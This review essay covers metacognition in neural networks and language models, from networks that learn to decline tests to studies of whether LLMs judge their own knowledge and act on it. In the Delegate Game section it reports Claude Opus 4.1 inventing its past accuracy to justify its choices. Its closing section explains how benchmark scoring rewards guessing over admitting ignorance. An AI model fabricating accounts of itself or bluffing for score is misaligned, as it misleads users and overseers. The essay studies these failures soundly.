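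One can argue that a monkey's brain resembles ours and that similar behaviour may come with similar experience, but this argument does not apply to the network. If anything, the Nagoya result weakens the case for using the decline option as a marker of consciousness in animals, because it shows that a simple system can pass the test. Anyone who thinks that passing shows consciousness in a monkey must either say the same of the network or identify what else the monkey has.

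## Can networks learn this without evolution?

Small networks can learn to bet on their own decisions, or to decline a test, without evolutionary search. However, the best examples concern perception more than memory, and none of the examples below repeats Hampton's memory test. They also differ in how much of the judgment the researchers supplied.

These networks learned by gradient training. This method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, rather than trying random changes. In supervised learning, the trainer gives the network the right answer to each example, while in reinforcement learning the network only receives a reward that depends on what it did.

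### A network that bets on another network

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, built pairs of networks in which the first performs a task and the second places a high or low bet on whether the first is right. The pairs model experiments by Persaud and colleagues, who used bets to test whether people are aware of the knowledge behind their decisions. One subject, GY, has blindsight, so he can sometimes locate things without being aware of seeing them. When a stimulus in his blind field was faint, he located it better than chance but bet poorly.

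The first network learns to reproduce its input at its output. A layer of comparator units sits between the two networks. Each unit subtracts one output from the matching input. Suppose the input is (1, 0, 1). If the output is (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), the differences are small, but if it is (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), they are large. The second network bets according to a weighted sum of these differences. It learns the weights from examples in which the trainer tells it whether the first network was right.

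Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 of these pairs, then tested them on the patterns they had learned and on noisier versions. The first network got 80% of the clear patterns right and 78.5% of the noisy ones. The second network bet advantageously (high on a right answer or low on a wrong one) on 66% of trials with clear patterns but only 48.5% with noisy ones, which the researchers describe as chance.

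This is the agreement score, which can be misleading. A network that always bet high would have scored 78.5% on the noisy patterns. The researchers give each percentage as a sum of two parts. The larger part must be high bets on right answers, because there were too few errors for it to be low bets on wrong ones. The other figures follow from that:

| | Noisy patterns | Clear patterns |
|---|---|---|
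| Right answer, high bet | 29% | 50.5% |
| Right answer, low bet | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| Wrong answer, high bet | 2% | 4.5% |
| Wrong answer, low bet | 19.5% | 15.5% |
| Type 2 d-prime | 0.99 | 1.09 |

Noise mostly made the second network bet high less often, on 31% of trials instead of 55%. It still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a network can learn to judge another network's answers, but it is a doubtful model of performance without awareness.

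A second simulation tested whether the betting would transfer to new material. The researchers first trained the pair on random patterns, giving the first network a chance to learn only half of them. They then reset the first network, left the second unchanged, and trained the first on strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar. After short training, the first network was right 71.8% of the time, and 56% of bets were advantageous. Longer training raised its accuracy to 98%. At that accuracy, a network that always bet high would make almost no bad bets.

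The second network had never learned to bet on letter strings, so its bets could not depend on particular stimuli. The first network reproduces well what it has learned, so the comparator measures something like familiarity. This simulation is therefore also closer to a memory judgment than the blindsight simulation is. But the first network's learning builds up over many examples and doesn't decay during a trial, whereas Hampton's monkeys had to judge whether they still remembered one picture.

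The quality of the bets also depends on how much the first network has learned. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, a later discussion of these simulations, emphasises that the second network's representations improve gradually as the first network learns.

### Learning to decline from reward alone

Pasquali and colleagues trained the second network by giving it the correct bets. In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang (2017) trained their network with rewards alone. Their task is based on an experiment in which monkeys watch moving dots and report whether they are going left or right. In place of the dots, the network receives two noisy signals, one for each direction, and must wait for a cue before answering. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and answering too early loses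 1.

On a random half of the trials, the network can also choose a sure option worth 0.7. The option appears only during the delay after the signals have ended, so the network has to decide on a direction on every trial. By the threshold rule, it should choose the sure option whenever its chance of being right is below 0.7. A guess between two directions earns 0.5 on average, so the sure option earns 0.2 more than guessing, compared with only 0.1 more in the Nagoya task.

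The trained network chose the sure option more often when the evidence was weak or brief. It was also more accurate when it turned the sure option down than when it wasn't offered one, even for evidence of the same strength and duration. The monkeys had shown both patterns. The overall rate of sure choices is less informative, because the researchers set their training target for networks that chose the sure option 40% to 50% of the time.

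*A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* reports a similar result from a network trained differently, to learn sequences of events. This network also chose the sure option more often when the motion was weak or brief. This pattern alone is weaker evidence, because a network could produce it by responding only to how hard the stimulus is.

In Song and colleagues' network, the activity that encodes the decision also seems to encode confidence. The unit they show was more active when the evidence favoured one direction, less active when it favoured the other, and in between when the network chose the sure option. This fits Carruthers's first-order explanation of the monkeys' behaviour.

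The system does have a part that looks more like a meta level, a second recurrent network called the value network. During training, it reads the activity of the decision network and predicts how much reward is coming. If the actual reward is higher than predicted, training makes the chosen action more likely. In a simpler version of the task without the sure option, the prediction rises with the evidence for either direction, so it works as an estimate of the chance of being right. However, the decision network never receives this estimate, so it chooses the sure option without using it.

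The judgment is also less private than the one in the Nagoya network. Much of the variation between trials of equal difficulty comes from noise in the signals, so an observer with a record of those signals could estimate fairly well how likely the network was to answer correctly. Although the network has to hold its decision for more than a second, the researchers did not test whether it declined more often after longer delays. They trained another network to compare two vibration frequencies presented about three seconds apart, which does require memory, but they did not offer that network a sure option. Adding one would have brought the experiment much closer to Hampton's.

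### Using uncertainty without being asked about it

Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained simple networks on nine tasks, most of which reward taking uncertainty into account. They gave the networks only the right answers as feedback and did not ask them to bet or decline.

In one task, the network receives two noisy readings of the same quantity and has to estimate it. Suppose the readings are 10 and 16, and the errors in the second have four times the variance of those in the first. The best estimate weights the first reading by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, which gives 11.2. A network that ignored reliability would weight them equally and answer 13.

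Orhan and Ma trained one network on only 50 examples, and the two readings were equally reliable in every example. They then tested it on readings whose signal strength differed by up to a factor of five. The network gave more weight to the more reliable reading, and its typical error was only 10.9% above the best possible.

The way the inputs encoded reliability partly explains this success. A more reliable reading reached the network as stronger activity, so a network that only added its inputs together would give that reading more weight. But when the researchers made reliability affect the inputs in more complicated ways, networks trained on those inputs also came close to the best possible performance.

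To test whether a network kept information about its uncertainty, the researchers froze its trained middle layer and connected it to a new network that also received a third reading. The new network needed information about how reliable the first two readings were, which it could get only from the frozen layer. It performed almost as well as possible. The frozen layer must therefore have preserved this information, even though the original task required only an estimate.

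The way the networks represented uncertainty depended on the task. In some tasks, stronger evidence left fewer units active but made those units more active, so the average stayed about the same. The uncertainty was in the sparsity of the activity, meaning how few units produced most of it. In other tasks, it was mainly in the average level. A researcher looking for a single confidence neuron in these networks could therefore miss the signal.

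Most of these tasks involve perception, but one requires memory. In Kalman filtering, a network tracks a changing quantity through a series of noisy readings. At each step, it combines its stored estimate with the new reading, giving more weight to the more reliable one. If the stored estimate has a variance of 4 and the new reading a variance of 1, the estimate should get a weight of 0.2. A network that does this well has to keep track of how reliable its stored estimate is, which is close to metamemory.

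The uncertainty here, though, comes from unreliable readings and changes in the world, not from damage to the stored estimate. The network also has no choice that depends on its uncertainty alone. But the frozen-layer test suggests that adding an option to decline might be fairly easy, because the network already contains the information required.

### Building the confidence signal in

Researchers can also build a confidence signal into a network's memory. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) did this in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, using a network that learns abstract rules about images. For each image, the network stores a description and a key, which is a label it generates. When a new image arrives, the network compares it with every stored description and retrieves a mixture of the keys, weighted towards the best matches.

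These weights always add up to 1, so the network retrieves something even when nothing matches. Webb and colleagues therefore attached a confidence value to what the network retrieves:

c = σ(γs + β)

Here, s is the similarity between the new image and a stored one, γ and β are numbers the network learns, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if γ is 2 and β is −3, a similarity of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 and a similarity of 0 gives 0.05.

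The researchers also trained a version without this value. On a task of judging whether two images were the same, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, which is chance. This happened because the memory contains only the first image when the second arrives, so the first image's key gets a weight of 1 however poor the match. The network then retrieves the same thing whether the images are the same or different.

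Without the confidence value, the network took much longer to learn to pick which of two pairs of images had the same relation as a third pair, but it eventually did about as well. Removing the value had no effect on two other tasks, because they only required finding the best match, not judging how good it was.

Accuracy on the same-or-different task also returned to 100% without the built-in value when the memory instead contained one learned default entry from the start. When a new image matched nothing else well, the default entry had more influence on what the network retrieved, and this was enough to signal a poor match. Webb and colleagues point out that a memory with many entries could provide a similar signal without a separate confidence value.

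Removing the signal and retraining the network is more informative than observing that the signal exists, because it shows which tasks need the information. But the signal measures how well a new image matches a stored one, which almost gives the answer in the same-or-different task. The stored images also don't decay, so the network never has to judge whether it has forgotten one.

### How long to search

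Declining a test is a single decision, but a person who can't recall a name has to keep deciding whether to go on trying. The recall model by Callaway and colleagues treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the aim is to find the best moment to give up. Oh and Gobet explain that the model turns Nelson and Narens's theory into a series of decisions about mental effort. As evidence builds up during the search, a supervising process compares the expected benefit of searching further with the effort it would take.

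A much simpler example shows why estimated memory strength matters. Suppose a person believes with probability q that a name is in memory. If it is, each second of searching has a 20% chance of finding it. Recalling the name earns 1 point, and each second of searching loses 0.05 points. Another second earns 0.2q points on average, so the person should keep searching while q is above 0.25. Each second without success lowers q, because a search is more likely to fail if the name isn't there.

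Someone who starts out 90% sure that the name is in memory should give up after 15 seconds without success, someone who starts at 50% should give up after 5 seconds, and someone who starts at 20% shouldn't search at all. A yes-or-no feeling of knowing would not distinguish the first two people, so a graded signal is useful here, although it adds nothing in a decline task with a fixed reward.

Callaway and colleagues derive the best policy from the rewards and penalties instead of training a network to find it. Oh and Gobet describe a case where training used a similar principle. De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded a language model for reasoning that made the right answer more likely, minus a penalty for each token (piece of text) it wrote. The model learned to reason briefly about easy problems and longer about hard ones. This experiment involved reasoning rather than recall, but it suggests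 that gradient training can produce sensible decisions about how much effort to use.

### What evolution adds

Song and colleagues' network learned to decline sensibly from reward, so evolution isn't necessary for this. But evolution shaped more of the network in the Nagoya experiment than training did in theirs. Song and colleagues chose the number of units and allowed 10% of the possible connections in the decision network. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it can hold information about a trial only in its activity. The Nagoya search also determined the number of neurons, which of them were modulatory, and how connections changed within a trial.

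Gradient training could also do some of this. The formula for the Nagoya learning rule is smooth, so a programmer could in principle calculate how a small change in any of its five numbers would affect the score. One of the networks that Webb and colleagues used for comparison already has a learned rule for updating its memory. The number and type of neurons are harder to set this way, because there is no small step between an ordinary neuron and a modulatory one, while an evolutionary search can try both.

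This flexibility may require far more trials. Song and colleagues' networks learned the simpler motion task, without the sure option, in about 7,000 trials, whereas each Nagoya run used 90 million attempts. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but the gap is very large.

Gradient training on a memory task can also run into problems the Nagoya group faced. In *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Haviv, Rivkind and Barak (2019) trained networks to name an image after a delay and to report "null" at all other times. With straightforward training, the networks reported "null" every time and stopped improving. They learned the task only when training began with a few kinds of image or short delays. The Nagoya group's early generations of memory training may have served the same purpose.

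Haviv and colleagues' trained networks also forgot some kinds of image sooner than others when the delay was much longer than in training. If such a network had a decline option, it could do fairly well by declining whenever it had seen an image of a kind it forgets sooner. Some of the Nagoya group's 2019 networks used the same shortcut, so researchers would still need to examine the mechanism in networks trained by gradient methods.

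None of these studies used both evolution and gradient training on the same task. Their results therefore can't show whether evolution is more likely than gradient training to produce a network that reads its own memory, or whether the task and the available network components matter more. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the Nagoya task, with the same types of neuron and the same rewards, and count how many runs of each produced a network that reads its stored pattern.

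## Do language models know what they know, and act on it?

The Nagoya network had to judge whether it still held a pattern it had received moments earlier, whereas a language model has to judge whether it ever learned a fact. The model stores what it learned in billions of weights, which normally stay fixed after training, so experimenters can't make it forget by lengthening the delay before a question. If the model can't produce a fact, the training text may have omitted it or mentioned it too rarely, or the question may not have prompted the model to recall it.

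Some of Hampton's methods also work with language models. Asking about an invented athlete is like leaving out the sample, because there is nothing to remember. Researchers can also ask the same question in two separate sessions, once with an option to decline and once without. Because the second session contains no trace of the first, they can check whether the model would have correctly answered each question it declined. Hampton's forced tests could only provide average accuracy.

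Public cues are much harder to exclude with language models than in Hampton's experiments. Hampton could use new pictures every day, but the wording of a question often shows how obscure the answer is, and a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people find difficult. It could decline every question about minor footballers without using any information it has stored about them. A statement such as "I'm not sure" is also weak evidence that a model is judging its own memory, because people often say it in the training text.

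*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) traces research on this question back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If a question has four options, researchers can treat the probabilities of the letters A to D as confidence levels and check how well calibrated they are. Ackerman regards such calibration as a rudimentary form of self-knowledge. Good calibration shows that an outside observer can use the probabilities, but it does not show that the model can use them.

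### Answer, or pass the question to a teammate

Ackerman drew on the animal experiments to design a test that does not depend on a model's self-reports. In his Delegate Game, the model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximise the team's correct answers. Before the game, the model receives information about the teammate's performance on an earlier set of questions, 50 in his example.

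The threshold rule applies, with the teammate's accuracy in place of the reward for declining. If the teammate gets 40% of questions right, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%, so it has to estimate the teammate's accuracy as well as its own.

Ackerman tested models from six companies, all released between early 2024 and August 2025, so his results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. He used 447 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 500 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. He first had every model answer all the questions without a teammate to find out which ones it could get right.

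He then measured whether the models tended to keep the questions they could answer, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question and, for GPQA, how hard people had rated it. For models that reveal their token probabilities, he also asked what share of college-educated people would know the answer. He used the partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together after removing the effect of other variables. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

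Many models had a positive correlation that chance could not easily explain, and newer models generally did better. But the highest correlation across 17 models and four question sets was only 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets. The models did no better on factual questions than on reasoning questions.

A correlation of 0.3 is less weak than it looks, because a model can act only on the confidence signal it has, and that signal may be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Suppose a model would get 50 questions out of 100 right, and its signal is high for 35 of those and for 15 of the others. If it kept exactly the questions with a high signal, the correlation between its choices and its accuracy would be only 0.4. The signal in this example has an area under the type 2 ROC curve of 0.7. The areas Ackerman calculated from token probabilities were between 0.5 and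 0.75, so most of these models could not have reached a correlation close to 1.

He therefore also compared the models' choices with the entropy of their earlier answers, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the options. A model that gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits, while one that gives all four options 25% has an entropy of 2 bits. The correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This correlation is the better measure of whether a model uses its signal, because entropy reflects the model's own uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty is justified.

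The token probabilities come from the final step of the calculation, so the model cannot use them to make its decision. Ackerman proposes that an earlier internal signal influences both the probabilities and the decision. The correlation fits this explanation but does not prove it, because he could remove only the cues he had measured, and a model may respond to subtler signs that a question is obscure.

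The visible cues he did measure often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty. But nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with the models delegating more of the questions they were better at. Several models, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they had done better than average on them.

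Another problem was that some models rarely delegated to the teammate, even when it had answered every earlier question correctly. OpenAI's models almost always had a significant bias towards answering, which Ackerman suspects came from training after the initial learning from text. This is a failure of control, since a model can have low confidence in an answer and still give it.

A model can always answer or always delegate without knowing what it knows, so its self-knowledge helps only if the team scores higher than both the model and its teammate would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams did substantially worse than their better member.

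A model might delegate only because no single answer is likely enough to beat delegation as the next token. Hampton avoided a similar problem by making his monkeys choose before they saw the test pictures. Ackerman ran a version in which selected models first chose whether to answer, and saw the question again only if they chose to. The effect was smaller but generally remained. However, the models still saw the full question before choosing, so a possible answer could have influenced the choice before they wrote anything.

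He also compared the game with simpler tests. When models rated their own confidence, their ratings depended more on the visible cues than their decisions to delegate did. In another version, a right answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost one and passing earned nothing, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Decisions to pass depended more on how hard the model thought people would find the question than decisions to delegate did. A game that lets a model decline to answer is therefore not necessarily a good test of self-knowledge.

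When the prompt allowed Claude Opus 4.1 to explain its choices, it sometimes made up its past accuracy. One explanation gave its score on the earlier questions as 22% and another gave it as 64%, and each figure supported the choice it had made. These explanations are a poor guide to what caused the decisions, which is a good reason to test behaviour instead.

*Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning*, by Maxime Griot and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025), is more negative. Ackerman cites the same paper as evidence that models can sometimes report a lack of knowledge. The two descriptions are compatible, because an ability that works only sometimes would not be reliable enough for medicine.

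### Changing an answer it cannot see

The Delegate Game tests whether a model can tell how likely it is to be right, while Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether it can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it answered in the first session, but not its answer. The prompt says, sometimes falsely, that this answer was wrong, and tells the model to choose a different one. A model that can work out what it would have answered should avoid giving that answer again.

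Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording of a prompt has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version in which he told the model that its earlier answer had been "lost in transmission" and asked it to choose again. To score each model, he took the percentage of answers it changed in the game, subtracted the percentage it changed after the neutral prompt, and divided the result by the percentage it left unchanged after the neutral prompt. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, its score is (50 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.375.

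Many models scored above zero, but there are simpler ways to change an answer. Ackerman tested three on the multiple-choice questions, using models that reveal their token probabilities:

- The model might choose at random. But every model that changed more answers in the game was right more often than chance on questions it had previously got wrong, so it was not choosing at random.
- It might pick an option it considers implausible. In that case, it should not favour the option that was its second choice the first time. Most models did favour their second choice, but several did not.
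- It might make its choice noisier, which would raise the entropy of its answers. Entropy did rise for several models, so Ackerman could not rule this out for them.

Three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, passed all these checks on both question sets. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite passed on GPQA but showed no increase in changed answers on the factual questions.

Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Picking at random from the four options, without knowing the original answer, would change it 75% of the time, and all the models were well below that. They were also more likely to change low-confidence answers, although a model that could predict its own answers should be best at avoiding its high-confidence ones.

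Even a language model that succeeds may not need a model of itself. An instruction to choose a different answer could simply weaken the strongest option, so that the second choice becomes the strongest. The language model would be controlling its answer without needing to represent that it had given a different one before.

### Monitoring without control

A system can monitor itself without acting on the result. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls such monitoring passive and gives the example of a self-driving car with a subsystem that reports errors but cannot change how the car drives. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have a similar problem.

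Cao and colleagues gave nine models 100 problems that involved text, code or images. They instructed each model to rate from 0 to 1, before solving a problem and without calculating anything, how strongly it felt it knew the answer. After solving the problem, the model rated how sure it was of its answer. Cao and colleagues call the second rating a judgment of learning, but psychologists usually call it a confidence judgment.

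In most models, higher ratings went with higher accuracy. The table shows how well the second rating worked for five of the models. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so an error of 0.41 is a gap of about 41 percentage points.

| Model | Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.171 |
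| GPT-OSS | 0.873 | 0.408 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.737 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.655 | 0.518 |

GPT-OSS was the best at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, even though its confidence was far from its accuracy. Sonnet 4.6 was the best calibrated, but it also solved the most problems, 58 of the 100. A model that always reports high confidence will look better calibrated if it is usually right, so some of Sonnet's advantage may come from problem-solving skill rather than better self-knowledge.

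Cao and colleagues then asked whether the models reasoned for longer when they were less confident, and found no consistent pattern. Several models with publicly available weights wrote more when they were confident, the opposite of what one would expect, but Anthropic's models often wrote less, which looks like at least some sensible control. Length is a crude measure, because a problem may require many steps even if the model is sure how to solve it.

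To put the ratings to use, the researchers built a program, which they call a metacognitive harness, that controls the model from outside:

1. The model rates whether it knows the answer, then solves the problem and rates its solution.
2. A small classifier, fitted to that model's results on the 100 problems, uses the two ratings to decide whether to accept the solution or try again.
3. If the model tries again, it sees its earlier answers, its confidence in them and its reasons for that confidence, but not its earlier reasoning.
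4. If there are several attempts, the model acts as a judge in a fresh session and picks one without seeing the ratings.

With this program, Sonnet 4.6 raised its accuracy on 1,859 benchmark questions from 48.3% to 56.9%. It averaged 2.4 attempts per question, and the cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and combining them gave an accuracy of only 53.7% and cost $1.42 per question.

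With more attempts, accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where the model had low confidence in its first answer, but fell from 67% to 64% where it had high confidence. The confidence ratings therefore showed which problems were worth retrying.

It is less clear that the ratings caused the overall improvement. The program also gives the model feedback on its earlier attempts and uses a judge to choose among them, and either could help by itself. The most direct comparison is with a version that retried problems at random, with the same average number of attempts. On a sample of 100 questions, random retries scored 45.7%, the full program 47.0%, and a single attempt 44.0%. The 1.3-point difference between the full program and random retries is about one question, and the confidence interval for the full program runs from 37% to 57%. A random-retry comparison on all 1,859 questions would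 be much more convincing.

Cao and colleagues also found that confidence varied much less between attempts at the same problem (typical standard deviation 0.048) than between problems (0.270). The ratings may therefore reflect how hard a problem looks more than whether a particular solution is right. Unlike Ackerman, Cao and colleagues did not control for visible signs of difficulty, so their results are weaker evidence that the models judge their own knowledge.

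In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model does the monitoring here, while a human-designed program does much of the control. The evolved Nagoya network does both. But the title of Cao and colleagues' paper, which says that models "do not act" on what they know, is slightly too strong, since Ackerman's results suggest that many models act on it weakly and inconsistently.

### Features for known and unknown names

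Researchers can also look inside a language model for the signal they try to infer from these experiments. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the analysis on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

As a model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number usually has no clear meaning. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, chosen from a much larger set. Features are often easier to interpret than single numbers. One might be active only when the text is about a particular subject.

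They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the cases in between. They then looked for features that were active at the end of a known name but not an unknown one, or the reverse. If a feature is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones, its separation score is 0.85. To find general features, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of entity.

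The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active for Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, while another was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, as expected if they mark missing knowledge.

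Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features to see whether they affected behaviour. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. It could also make the model decline questions about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature had the opposite effect. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer when this feature was strengthened.

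These changes were about twice the size of the model's normal activity in those layers, so they show more about what the features can do than what they usually do. In a test more informative about normal operation, the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the unknown-entity pattern, and it declined to answer far less often. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

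The features also influence recall. Later parts of the model collect facts about an entity by attending to its name, and they attend more closely to known names. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names. The core modulatory neuron in the evolved network likewise helped with both remembering the pattern and judging whether it was there.

When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and strengthening the known-entity feature moved its answer only slightly further towards "yes". A model can therefore have a fairly good internal signal of what it knows and still report it badly.

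In an older version of Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Used alone, it separated the two with an area under the curve of 0.732, which is far from perfect. Such a signal is closer to judging a particular answer than recognising a name is.

### How a familiar name can produce a confident error

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who work at Anthropic, found a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer. When it recognises a name, features for known entities suppress this default so that it can respond. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the mechanism can misfire when the model recognises a name but lacks the specific knowledge it needs.

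Recognising a name and knowing a fact are different things. Suppose, for illustration, that the tendency to decline starts at 2, recognition subtracts up to 3 from it, and the model declines if the result is above zero:

| Question | Recognition | Remaining tendency to decline | Does the model have the fact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous athlete's sport | 3 | −1 | yes | correct answer |
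| An invented athlete's sport | 0 | 2 | no | declines |
| The title of a minor paper by a well-known researcher | 2.5 | −0.5 | no | confident error |
| An obscure person's job, which the model happened to learn | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes | declines needlessly |

In the third row, the model recognises the researcher but does not know the paper. Recognition removes the tendency to decline, so the model produces the most plausible title it can, which can sound as fluent as a correct one. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example of a name that might be familiar enough to cause this.

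The evolved network probably has a similar weakness, since a memory that has changed into another pattern can pass its check.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* later extended the search beyond English and found shared entity features spread over layers 4 to 10. Steering also worked when the model's knowledge was wrong (in Arabic, it placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai), so these features do not guarantee that a recalled fact is true. Another later paper, *Entity recognition as a selective modulator of in context*, found that a name can also affect what a model says. Given the name Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary, Llama 3.1 ranked isolation or quarantine first among public health measures regardless of the laboratory results.

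Both studies used models released in 2024. *HalluSAE* (2026) links individual features to particular kinds of error, including confusion between entities and shifted numbers. This supports the broader idea that errors leave recognisable traces inside a model, but it does not replicate the finding of known and unknown features. None of the three studies shows whether this is also how the strongest models of 2026 decide when to answer.

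### Is this introspection?

Researchers disagree about whether language models can observe their own internal states. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (July 2026) describes the findings on several related abilities as generally mixed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the model's report must depend on internal information that nobody could recover from the input alone. This closely matches Hampton's distinction between public and private mechanisms. The second is that the model must represent something about its own first-order states, not just respond to them, which closely matches Carruthers's requirement of a second-order representation.

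They first re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues. That team had sorted sentences into two groups by a model's internal activity, then shown the model examples and asked it to sort new sentences. The model did better than chance, which the team took as evidence that it could monitor that activity. But the groups also reflected the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described something unethical, so the model could have sorted them by meaning alone.

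Singh and colleagues broke this link by shuffling the labels used to define the groups. The new groups still depended on the model's activity but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common group. In a second version of the experiment, a simple classifier that saw only the model's initial encoding of the words did as well as the model or better.

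A study of conflicting beliefs had the same weakness. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false evidence, such as a text placing France's capital in Rome, and asked them to predict which of their two beliefs was stronger. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", with no information about any conflict, predicted this about as well as the models did, and slightly better in most comparisons.

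In the third experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked them whether they detected an injected "thought". The models sometimes noticed the injection and rarely reported one that had not happened. This satisfies the first condition, because nothing in the input reveals the injection. But every trial with an injection was also unusual, so a model could succeed just by detecting that something was odd.

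Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, without any change to its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had been manipulated. When the researchers added a separate response option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

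This resembles the Nagoya group's 2019 disturbance detector, which did not read the stored memory. However, Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, so they have not shown that his result has the same explanation. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that language models lack introspection.

In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed a different standard, under which a model introspects only if it judges itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Felix Binder and colleagues had found in 2024 that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models with equal information did, which comes close to meeting this standard. But they had trained the models for the task, and Singh and colleagues point out that a model could succeed by simulating its own answer, which requires no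 second-order representation.

Ackerman's Delegate Game has the same limitation. Even if a private signal guides delegation, the signal could be a weak tendency to answer, as Carruthers suggested for monkeys.

These objections matter less for metamemory if the Nagoya group's second criterion is strict enough, because that criterion only requires the judgment to draw on what the system has stored. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found partly meet it. They depend on what the model learned in training, but they seem to detect that a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact.

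Miyamoto disabled monkeys' judgment of their own memory while leaving the memory almost intact, which suggests a similar test for language models. Preventing a model from producing the unknown-entity pattern weakens its judgment in a comparable way, and researchers could check whether it still recalls known facts as well as before. If it does, the judgment is separate from the memory. If recall also changes, the judgment is part of the process that retrieves the fact. Recall might change because the same features affect how closely the model attends to a name.

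## Does training reward a language model for admitting ignorance?

Ackerman suspected that OpenAI's models had acquired their bias towards answering in the later stages of training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at OpenAI, propose a reason why training might have this effect. Most tests of language models give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so by the threshold rule, declining never improves a model's expected score. A model that developers train and select for its test scores should therefore learn to guess, and some of its guesses will be hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

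### Why guessing wins

Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 365 obscure people and gives one point for each right answer, with no penalty for wrong ones. A model that knows none of the birthdays scores zero if it admits this every time. If it names a random date every time, it will get about one right, even though the rest of its answers are false. The same reasoning applies to a model that can search the web, because the search may find nothing.

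Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, language models rate responses to real users from 1 to 10. They are instructed to give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors. "I don't know" can therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

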